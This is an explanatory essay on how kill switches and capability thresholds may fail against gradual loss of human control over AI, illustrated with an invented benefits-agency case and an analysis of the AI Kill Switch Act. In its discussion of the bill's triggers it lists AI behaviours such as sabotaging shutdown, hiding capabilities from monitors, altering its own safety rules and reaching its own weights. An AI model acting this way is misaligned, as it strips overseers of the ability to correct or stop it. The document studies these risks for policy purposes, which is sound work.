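# How emergency-oriented AI safety measures can miss or worsen slow loss of control

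## Sudden and slow loss of control, and what an emergency measure is

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers have in mind a powerful system breaking out of a developer's laboratory, while others worry about a society sliding into dependence over many years. Sudden loss of control happens through one event or a short chain of events, and slow loss of control happens through many small steps, none of which looks like a crisis. For example, an insurer might let a model settle small claims and later larger ones, or a ministry might let one draft its letters and later its rules. Each step is a delegation, meaning that an AI system starts to make or shape a decision that people used to make,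 and each may be sensible.

Many proposed AI safeguards are emergency measures, which stay inactive until a defined event or level, the trigger, is reached. A kill switch lets someone throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system quickly. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Some people want development to pause after a warning shot, a visible AI failure that stops short of catastrophe. A pivotal act, one decisive move to keep anyone from causing an AI catastrophe later, fits the definition more loosely because the people who carry it out choose when to act. It is harder than it looks to judge how these measures perform when control is lost slowly, partly because slow loss of control can happen in more than one way.

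### Two routes to losing control

The clearest definitions of sudden and slow loss of control come from work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, it comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

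The two scenarios also differ in mechanism. The decisive scenario has a single source, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose goals conflict with human ones. In the standard example, its makers ask it to make paperclips. It seizes computing power to help it do so, the extra computing power makes it better at seizing factories and energy grids, and nothing counteracts this cycle. The accumulative scenario has many sources, none of which needs to be superintelligent. One group of AI systems fills public debate with fabricated content, another unsettles the labour market, and another makes surveillance cheap. Each disrupts a different part of society. The disruptions amplify one another, and society gets worse at correcting itself, so the next disruption does more damage than it would have done a decade earlier.

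Kasirzadeh's argument is about resilience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about leverage, which explains how people could lose influence even if nothing collapses. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do their work. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs employees. This need gives people leverage that doesn't depend on formal rules. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose that leverage. Explicit control then weakens too, since people without wages have little to spend and a government with automated police has less reason to fear its voters. Losses in one domain spread to the others, because economic power buys political influence and political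 influence shapes the economy.

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares an automated state to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes. The analogy is loose, because oil states differ from democracies in many other ways and still need human police and soldiers, which an automated state might not.

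The same article uses an imagined hammer manufacturer to explain why people might go along with this. A competitor replaces its staff with robots and AI agents. The manufacturer's owner likes her employees and has known their families for years, but her customers want the cheapest hammers, so she must either do the same or close. Nobody in the story is foolish and no AI misbehaves. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks the abilities of AI-driven robots, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". Safeguards that look for misbehaviour would miss a takeover of this kind.

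Neither account is universally accepted as a forecast. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both leave out the resistance people would put up along the way. The line between dependence and disempowerment is also open to question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a high bar for disempowerment: people must have lost real influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, a country that relies on AI to assess taxes but could train human assessors again within two years is dependent but not disempowered. The standard depends on reversibility, meaning whether people could take back a delegated decision, how difficult that would be and how long it would take.

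### How slow erosion and sudden shock can join

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Civilisation has survived these harms. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Riots follow, old disinformation turns people against the authorities trying to restore order, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

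A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack after a terrible month, because earlier erosion determines how much harm a shock can do. Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to the story, and its figures are illustrative, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

Work that starts from sudden failure reaches a similar view. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an identifiable incident triggers a decisive failure, but the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that economic and strategic pressure will push society into a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause loss of control if a catalyst occurs. The catalyst could be an AI with the wrong goals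 or a malfunction. The playbook recommends emergency response plans, along with testing, monitoring and strict limits on what any system may do. The limits act on the build-up. However, the playbook sorts loss of control by the severity and persistence of events, and it leaves human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". This choice of method is defensible, but a government planning from the playbook would prepare mostly for the catalyst.

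Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group differ on how slow loss of control ends. The accumulative hypothesis includes a triggering event, so an emergency measure would eventually get its signal, though perhaps too late to help. Gradual disempowerment needs no such event, and people might keep losing influence until they had almost none without anything happening that would set off an alarm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two accounts. It defines gradual loss of control as erosion that lasts until a critical event, but then models it simply as a loss of jobs and livelihoods to AI. Its practical point applies to both accounts, which is that prevention at the source is difficult because people want the hazard itself, capable general-purpose AI.

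### The parts of an emergency measure

To see where a safeguard might fail, it helps to take it apart. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method for this from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a matter of control. A sensor reports on some process, a controller decides what to do about the report by following a control algorithm, and an actuator carries the decision out. An emergency measure has corresponding parts:

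- What people watch. This is the sensor: test scores, incident reports, logs of an AI system's behaviour.
- The trigger. This is the rule in the control algorithm that says when to act, such as a test score above a limit or an incident that causes deaths.
- Who acts. The controller may be a company's board, a regulator or a minister, with or without the legal power to insist.
- What the action does. The actuator may turn the system off, restrict its access or stop the training of new models.

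Each of these can fail when control is lost slowly. The sensor usually monitors the AI, but the erosion happens among people, in staffing, training and habits. The trigger may respond to one large change but not to many small ones.

Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take an AI system offline but refuse to because they have come to depend on it. They may depend on it for revenue or essential services. The dependence can also be personal, when decision-makers have staked their reputations on the system and would rather not see the problem.

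The effect of turning off an AI system also depends on how long an organisation has used it. If the system arrived last month, the organisation goes back to working as it did before. After ten years, there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work without it.

Leveson also warns that control systems often degrade for years before an accident exposes several weaknesses at once, and that investigators then tend to address only the accident. She thinks they should examine how the organisation let its controls decay. An emergency measure that works correctly and ends the immediate danger could lead to the same mistake.

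### Three claims to keep apart

The complaint that emergency measures fail against slow loss of control contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Emergency measures miss slow loss of control.
2. Emergency measures make people complacent, that is, less watchful or readier to take risks because the safeguard exists.
3. Emergency measures justify more delegation, because someone can cite the safeguard as a reason to hand over a decision that would otherwise have stayed with people.

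The claim about missing can be true even if the claims about complacency and justification are false. A smoke alarm misses carbon monoxide, but that doesn't mean households with smoke alarms grow careless about their boilers or use the alarm to justify buying a worse one. The sensible response is to add a carbon monoxide detector and keep the smoke alarm. Complacency and justification would be more serious problems, because the safeguard would then add to the danger. Even so, it might be worth keeping if the sudden disaster it prevents is bad enough.

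Reading a measure's rules can largely show whether it misses slow loss of control, but showing that it makes the problem worse takes different evidence. Kasirzadeh's proposals suggest that emergency measures are a poor match for slow loss of control. For decisive risks, she wants centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants many oversight bodies that monitor their own sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risk across a banking system. She treats the two approaches as complementary. She does not say how much accumulated damage is critical, so the monitoring she recommends still lacks a trigger for action.

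Complacency, in the sense of claim 2, means that people lower their guard because a safeguard exists. Testing for it requires comparing the behaviour of people who have the safeguard with that of people who do not. It is easy to confuse with another problem that Barrett and colleagues describe, in which officials take a period without accidents as proof that their safeguards were unnecessary and relax them. Evidence of justification can be found in laws, contracts and approvals that cite a safeguard as grounds for letting an AI system decide.

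### An invented test case: the benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency hands forty kinds of decision to an AI system over four years, about ten a year. The agency starts with changes of address and ends with disability assessments. The AI always does what the agency intends and conceals nothing, and claimants get their money sooner.

Each handover removes 3% of the agency's remaining ability to work without the AI. Here, that ability means the share of its old caseload that the agency's own staff could decide correctly and on time if the AI stopped tomorrow. It falls because experienced assessors retire, nobody trains successors, and the manuals go out of date. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, described the process to CBS News as people losing skills they no longer practise and becoming reliant on the systems that replaced them.

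Since each loss is 3% of what is left, the losses multiply:

$$0.97^{40} \approx 0.30$$

The agency keeps about 74% of its original ability after the first year, 54% after the second, 40% after the third and 30% at the end. Its alarm triggers an emergency review whenever a single handover cuts the remaining ability by 10% or more. The alarm works correctly but never sounds, because each of the forty handovers cuts the remaining ability by only 3%. A 10% limit on the total loss since the start would have triggered a review at the fourth handover, in the fifth month.

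The 3% loss per handover is an assumption, and so is the premise that lost skill never returns. Regular drills might preserve much of the skill. The agency would keep 67% of its ability if it lost 1% per handover and 13% if it lost 5%, and the alarm would not go off in either case. The true rate in a real office would have to be measured separately.

Suppose that in the fifth year someone discovers a security flaw in the system. The minister has a working switch to shut it down, but the agency's staff can handle only 30 of every 100 claims, and the people who filed the other 70 need the money for rent. She may well leave the system running. This is still short of disempowerment, because the agency could hire and train enough staff to handle the claims again, though not by the end of the month.

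The case is set up so that the alarm misses slow loss. Whether the alarm also makes things worse depends on what would have happened without it. If the agency would have handed over the same forty kinds of decision at the same pace, with its staff just as attentive, the alarm did nothing to stop the erosion but did no harm. If clerks check fewer of the AI's decisions because they trust the alarm to catch trouble, it has made them complacent. And if the memo requesting the twenty-third handover, which takes the agency below half its original ability, cites the alarm's clean record as a reason for approval, the alarm has helped justify the delegation it was supposed to guard against.

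## Kill switches: the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

A kill switch is the clearest example of an emergency measure because it does nothing until someone uses it. American politicians proposed several in 2026. The most detailed is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It is specific enough to test clause by clause against a case of slow loss of control.

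### What the bill requires

The bill would apply only to large companies with large AI systems. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices, and the company must offer it to others as an online service. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

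A covered company would need the technical means to do four things:

- stop the system's inference, so that it no longer produces any output;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The company would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident and excludes any that occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing.

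1. Sabotage: sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Harm: the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment: the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

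These incidents trigger the government's emergency power. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary may then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and logs, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary verifies compliance and reports to Congress.

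A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of penalties would equal the entire $500 million revenue of a company that only just met the revenue test.

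The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it to pass before the new Congress begins in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

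Two related bills are no further along. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model on sale in the United States. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked him (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would cover ordinary uses of AI, such as software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

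In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September seeking recommendations on a kill switch, but not requiring one. State officials and outside experts had until 16 November to deliver them, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. His order goes beyond H.R. 9917 in one respect, the possibility of an independent organisation that would keep checking whether the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

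### The benefits agency and the four triggers

The hypothetical benefits agency made forty handovers in four years and kept only 30% of its ability to work without the AI, which behaved as intended throughout. Suppose the agency rents its AI from a company large enough for H.R. 9917 to cover. The bill does not define "operator", but on a natural reading the agency would be the operator.

The sabotage trigger applies only if someone has given a shutdown instruction, and nobody gives one during the four years. In the fifth year the minister learns of the security flaw but leaves the system running, which is not sabotage either. The clause does not specify that the AI itself must interfere with the shutdown, so a supplier that ignored the minister's instruction might activate the trigger. But she never gives the instruction, because a shutdown would be too damaging.

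Harm counts only if it comes from conduct that the developer or operator did not intend. The AI assesses claims just as the agency wants, so the clause does not apply, however much harm the agency's dependence causes later. A less reliable AI might trigger the clause. Underpaying 100,000 claimants by $1,000 each, for example, would reach the $100 million limit. The bill does not specify whether officials could add up small errors from several years. If they could, the limit would work as a cumulative trigger, one that responds to the total of many small changes. Even then, the total would cover only the money that claimants lost to errors, not the skill that the agency lost by delegating the work.

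The concealment trigger would not go off either, because the system's logs are complete and open to anyone. The logs don't record that assessors retired or that manuals went out of date.

That leaves the loss-of-control scenario. Disability assessment may well be a high-stakes setting, but the example about disobeying instructions in such a setting does not apply because the AI never disobeys. The example about changing operating rules comes closer, because an agency that relies on AI for its decisions might eventually let it rewrite the rules for disability payments too. However, the clause covers only unauthorised changes, and the agency's managers approve each one. The bill therefore would not apply, even though these approvals are how decisions pass from people to the AI.

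CISA could not easily close this gap by writing a broader rule. Roll Call reported that the agency would determine which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text lets the Secretary update only the definitions of a covered company and a covered system. Congress would have to pass another law to add a trigger for dependence.

Even the security flaw would not be enough for an order, because a flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident that "has occurred". Some supporters describe the bill more broadly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the clause on government orders does not mention credible risk, which appears in a passage on what companies should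 be technically able to do.

The triggers can miss sudden failures too. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that, because of the exclusion for testing, the triggers would apparently not cover a repeat of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI evaluation. Congress could fix that gap by rewording a sentence, but detecting slow loss of control would require a different kind of trigger, based on monitoring staff and their skills.

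The bill's triggers rightly don't apply to the benefits agency's AI, even though the agency is in trouble. Lieu and Moran wrote the bill for systems that "go rogue", and this one has not. A sudden federal order to turn it off would leave most claimants without a decision. The agency needs a way to take decisions back from the AI gradually, and some parts of the bill could help with that.

### Parts of the bill that could help

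When it writes the rules, CISA must consider requiring a "graduated" set of controls. Companies might need to be able to slow a system down, limit its computing power or its users, or disable one capability while leaving the rest running. The benefits agency could then stop using the AI for disability assessments but keep using it to process changes of address, which would be much easier than taking back forty kinds of decision at once.

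Such controls already exist for some products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. H.R. 9917 ties its graduated controls to evidence that a covered incident might happen, so the agency's slow decline would not activate them. But once a supplier has built the controls, a customer could request them for other reasons.

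The list of graduated measures also includes moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. This is the part of the bill that deals most clearly with people's reliance on these systems. A company could choose to go back to an earlier version, which would keep payments going if it did not share the new version's fault, but would not bring back the assessors. A backup that relied on trained people would preserve their skill, but it would cost more, and the bill does not require it.

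CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids. To do this properly, officials would have to find out which essential services run on which models. The bill calls for new rules every year, so they would have to look again each year and could see dependence on the models growing. But they would have no duty to reduce it, and might even treat it as a reason to demand weaker controls. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from public-records laws.

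Companies could do some of this work themselves. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises firms to list the business-critical processes that contain AI models, along with the suppliers and data behind them. Gary Barlet of Illumio recommends fallback plans and alternative models. Alternative models reduce a firm's dependence on one supplier, but its staff still get no practice at doing the work. Both men's companies sell security products, as does Kiteworks, which surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had forecast.

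### How dependence disables a working switch

Barrett and colleagues described controllers who refuse to take a system offline because they have come to depend on it. Some may be greedy or vain, but a careful, public-spirited official could also refuse.

Suppose that a system will cause harm $H$ with probability $p$ unless someone shuts it down, and that shutting it down costs $D$. Leaving it on has an expected cost of $pH$. Shutdown is therefore worthwhile only if

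$$pH > D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{D}{H}.$$

Suppose the harm $H$ is $1 trillion. Early on, when few organisations use the system, shutting it down costs $10 billion, so an official should do it if the probability of harm is above 1%. Ten years later, hospitals, banks and ministries all run on it, and a shutdown would cost $300 billion, so the probability would have to be above 30%. A warning of a 10% probability would have justified a shutdown in the early years but no longer does, even though the switch still works as well as before.

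The dollar figures are invented, and the calculation makes several assumptions:

- Shutdown prevents the harm completely. If it prevented only half, the bars would double to 2% and 60%.
- The harm stays the same size while dependence grows. A system that runs more of the economy could probably also do more damage. If $H$ rose to $3 trillion, the later bar would be 10% instead of 30%.
- The official counts every cost equally and cares only about averages. Someone who especially feared the worst outcome would act sooner. An official who expected blame for a blackout, and none for a disaster that might never come, would act later.
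- The only choices are a full shutdown and doing nothing. In the later case, a partial restriction that cost $30 billion and prevented half the harm would be worthwhile above 6%.

The graduated measures in H.R. 9917 matter for this last reason. The bill's backup provisions also help, by reducing $D$. A backup that prevented nine-tenths of the later disruption would cut the cost of a shutdown to $30 billion and lower the threshold to 3%.

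The same thing happens at the benefits agency on a smaller scale. If the minister had shut the system down just after the first handover, her staff could have handled 97 of every 100 claims, leaving three people waiting. After the fortieth handover, 70 of every 100 would be waiting. If every delayed claim does the same harm, $D$ has risen about 23-fold. The delays would also last longer, because an agency that has lost its trainers can't retrain staff quickly.

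Dependence matters less when the possible disaster is very large. If $H$ were $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy, a shutdown costing $300 billion would be worthwhile at any probability of disaster above 0.3%. People who worry most about a sudden AI takeover could reasonably say that no realistic level of dependence should prevent a shutdown. But the official who decides would still have to believe the warning. After years of good service from the system, that official might put the probability at one in a thousand, which is too low to justify the shutdown.

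Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports H.R. 9917, predicts in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". He presents this as a benefit, and it may be one. But if he is right, the switch would help to increase $D$, which would raise the threshold for using it. His prediction is an advocate's forecast, with no data behind it.

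### Where to cut

The calculation also assumed that someone knows what to turn off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why this can be hard to know. People could intervene at many levels, from the chips and data centres an AI runs on to the software and network connections that let it act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI.

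At any level the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator might block one address or cut the connections between many. A data centre might disconnect one chip or have all its power cut. Broader actions tend to cause more collateral disruption, but some incidents need them. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broad switches and a lot of coordination. In 2024, according to Axios, a think tank called the Center for New American Security proposed a more ambitious idea, AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence.

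Feldgoise and colleagues want answers to several questions before anyone orders a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that mechanism, how officials can reach the owner, and how anyone will verify that the mechanism worked.

These are good questions for a system that is attacking a power grid. For the benefits agency, the question about origin has no technical answer, because the trouble comes from retirements and cancelled training courses rather than from any level of the technology. The question about disruption is more useful, because officials would need to estimate $D$ to answer it, and they could do that before an emergency.

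Slow delegation can also make a kill switch technically less effective. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before you could shut it down. She was discussing an attack on national infrastructure, but slow delegation could create the same problem. Each new use adds another place to search and perhaps another owner to contact, so an order to one developer might stop only part of the system. The probability of harm needed to justify a shutdown would then rise, because the shutdown would cause more disruption and prevent less of the harm.

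### Who may order a shutdown

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it is justified. Existing proposals differ on who should decide. Kennedy would leave the decision to the companies. H.R. 9917 would let companies act on their own and would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to have their own switches and suggests that there could be an international one. The group's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who noticed a problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

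The American government has already caused one shutdown without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) presents Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

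This episode provides little evidence about dependence, because the models were new and customers had had little time to build their work around them. But it does strengthen the case for legislation, because the government may shut systems down whether or not Congress writes rules for doing so. H.R. 9917 would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the shutdown in court.

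The bill would also concentrate a good deal of power in the Secretary, who decides whether an incident has occurred, issues the order and then rules on the company's petition against it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. This would be a power over a few companies in a country that barely uses AI, but if hospitals, banks and local governments all ran on the same handful of models, whoever could turn those models off would have leverage over all of them and might only need to threaten a shutdown. A government could use that leverage against a company that had displeased it, or against a state that depended on the company's model.

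Leaving the switch with companies would not solve the problem. A company that can cut off any customer has leverage over its customers, and one that earns at least $500 million a year from a system has an obvious reason to keep that system running. Whether officials or companies hold the switch, a few people could keep tight control over AI while everyone else lost theirs, even though the switch is meant to keep humans in charge. Requiring a court or an independent body to confirm an order within days would reduce this risk, but making officials wait before acting could be disastrous in a fast emergency.

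### A way back from either failure

Defenders of kill switches can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that nobody can reverse a delegation if the AI cannot be turned off, so a working switch is valuable whether people are losing control suddenly or slowly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in the sponsors' announcement that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. He wants humans to "remain the ones who can say stop". On this view, because $D$ can grow too large, people should build backups to reduce it, but they should still have the switch, since an official without one could not act even if $D$ were zero.

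The reply is right about sudden failure but needs qualifying for slow loss, because most organisations that want to take work back from an AI can already do so. The benefits agency could end its contract without a federal shutdown power, and a better switch would not give it more assessors. A switch required years earlier would become useful if the supplier refused to let the agency leave or if the AI resisted.

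The switch's usefulness against slow loss also depends on what people test. California is considering a form of verification in which an independent organisation would check that the model stops when it should. The benefits agency's system would pass that test every year. If the inspectors also kept it off for an afternoon and counted how many claims the staff could handle without it, the number would fall each year.

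## Capability thresholds: how AI took over research work below the limit

A kill switch stops an AI after something has gone wrong. A developer uses a capability threshold to act earlier, when tests suggest that an AI could do serious harm but before it has done any. This earlier trigger may be better suited to slow loss of control, depending on what it measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented case. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, up from almost none in February. Anthropic still judged in August that its models had not reached the limit its safety policy sets for AI research.

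### If-then commitments

The best-known thresholds are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe all three as defining capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A threshold for biological weapons, for example, might be the ability to give a novice real help in making such a weapon. The developer runs tests and asks experts to judge whether a model has this ability. If it does, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer and better protection against theft.

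Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024. A developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or delay the model. (Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026.) People who disagree about when or whether dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on such a promise because it requires little until a model has such an ability, which also makes it an emergency measure.

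Developers also set thresholds for AI research itself. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI warned of an AI that improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. The resulting burst of progress could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought told Transformer that it matters most to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge.

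The companies set different thresholds. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the lower level is a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The higher level is fully automated research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

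These definitions all concern how capable or useful an AI is, or how fast research goes. None limits the share of research that people may hand over to AI. That share doesn't depend only on capability, since a company could build a model able to replace a research team and leave it unused, or hand over a great deal of work to a weaker model.

### Who does the work, and how fast it goes

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

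In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% for March, and by August the figure was 26%. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The figure is too high if the models overrate AI's part or if researchers settle important questions in conversations that never reach Slack. But a constant bias of either kind could hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

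The threshold depends instead on the speed of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September.

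A large shift in who does the work is compatible with a much smaller change in speed. Imagine a research project that used to take people 100 days. AI now does 26 days' worth of it instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The project takes 74 days, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast. More generally, if the parts of a project follow one another and AI makes a share $f$ of the work go $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

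$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic says it has met a textbook example, because Claude now produces so much code that human review holds up the work.

The 100-day project understates Anthropic's speed-up, because Claude also helps with most of the work it does not lead. If 90% of the work went 2.25 times as fast and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would go twice as fast, which would reach Anthropic's threshold. Both examples are illustrations, since the index may not measure shares of working time.

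The important case for slow loss of control is at the other extreme. Suppose Claude led all of the research but took exactly as long as people used to. Then $f = 1$ and $k = 1$, so $S = 1$. People would have handed over all the research without any measured speed-up. A company might do this to save money or because its staff preferred other work. However long the arrangement lasted, it would never reach a threshold for acceleration.

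Research also needs computing power for experiments, which is another reason more output per person doesn't translate directly into faster progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as one that helps an AI company as much as having its employees work five times faster. It adds that research may still speed up by less than that, because labour is only one input.

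Anthropic's figures show how far such measures can diverge. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

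### A line that nobody could see being crossed

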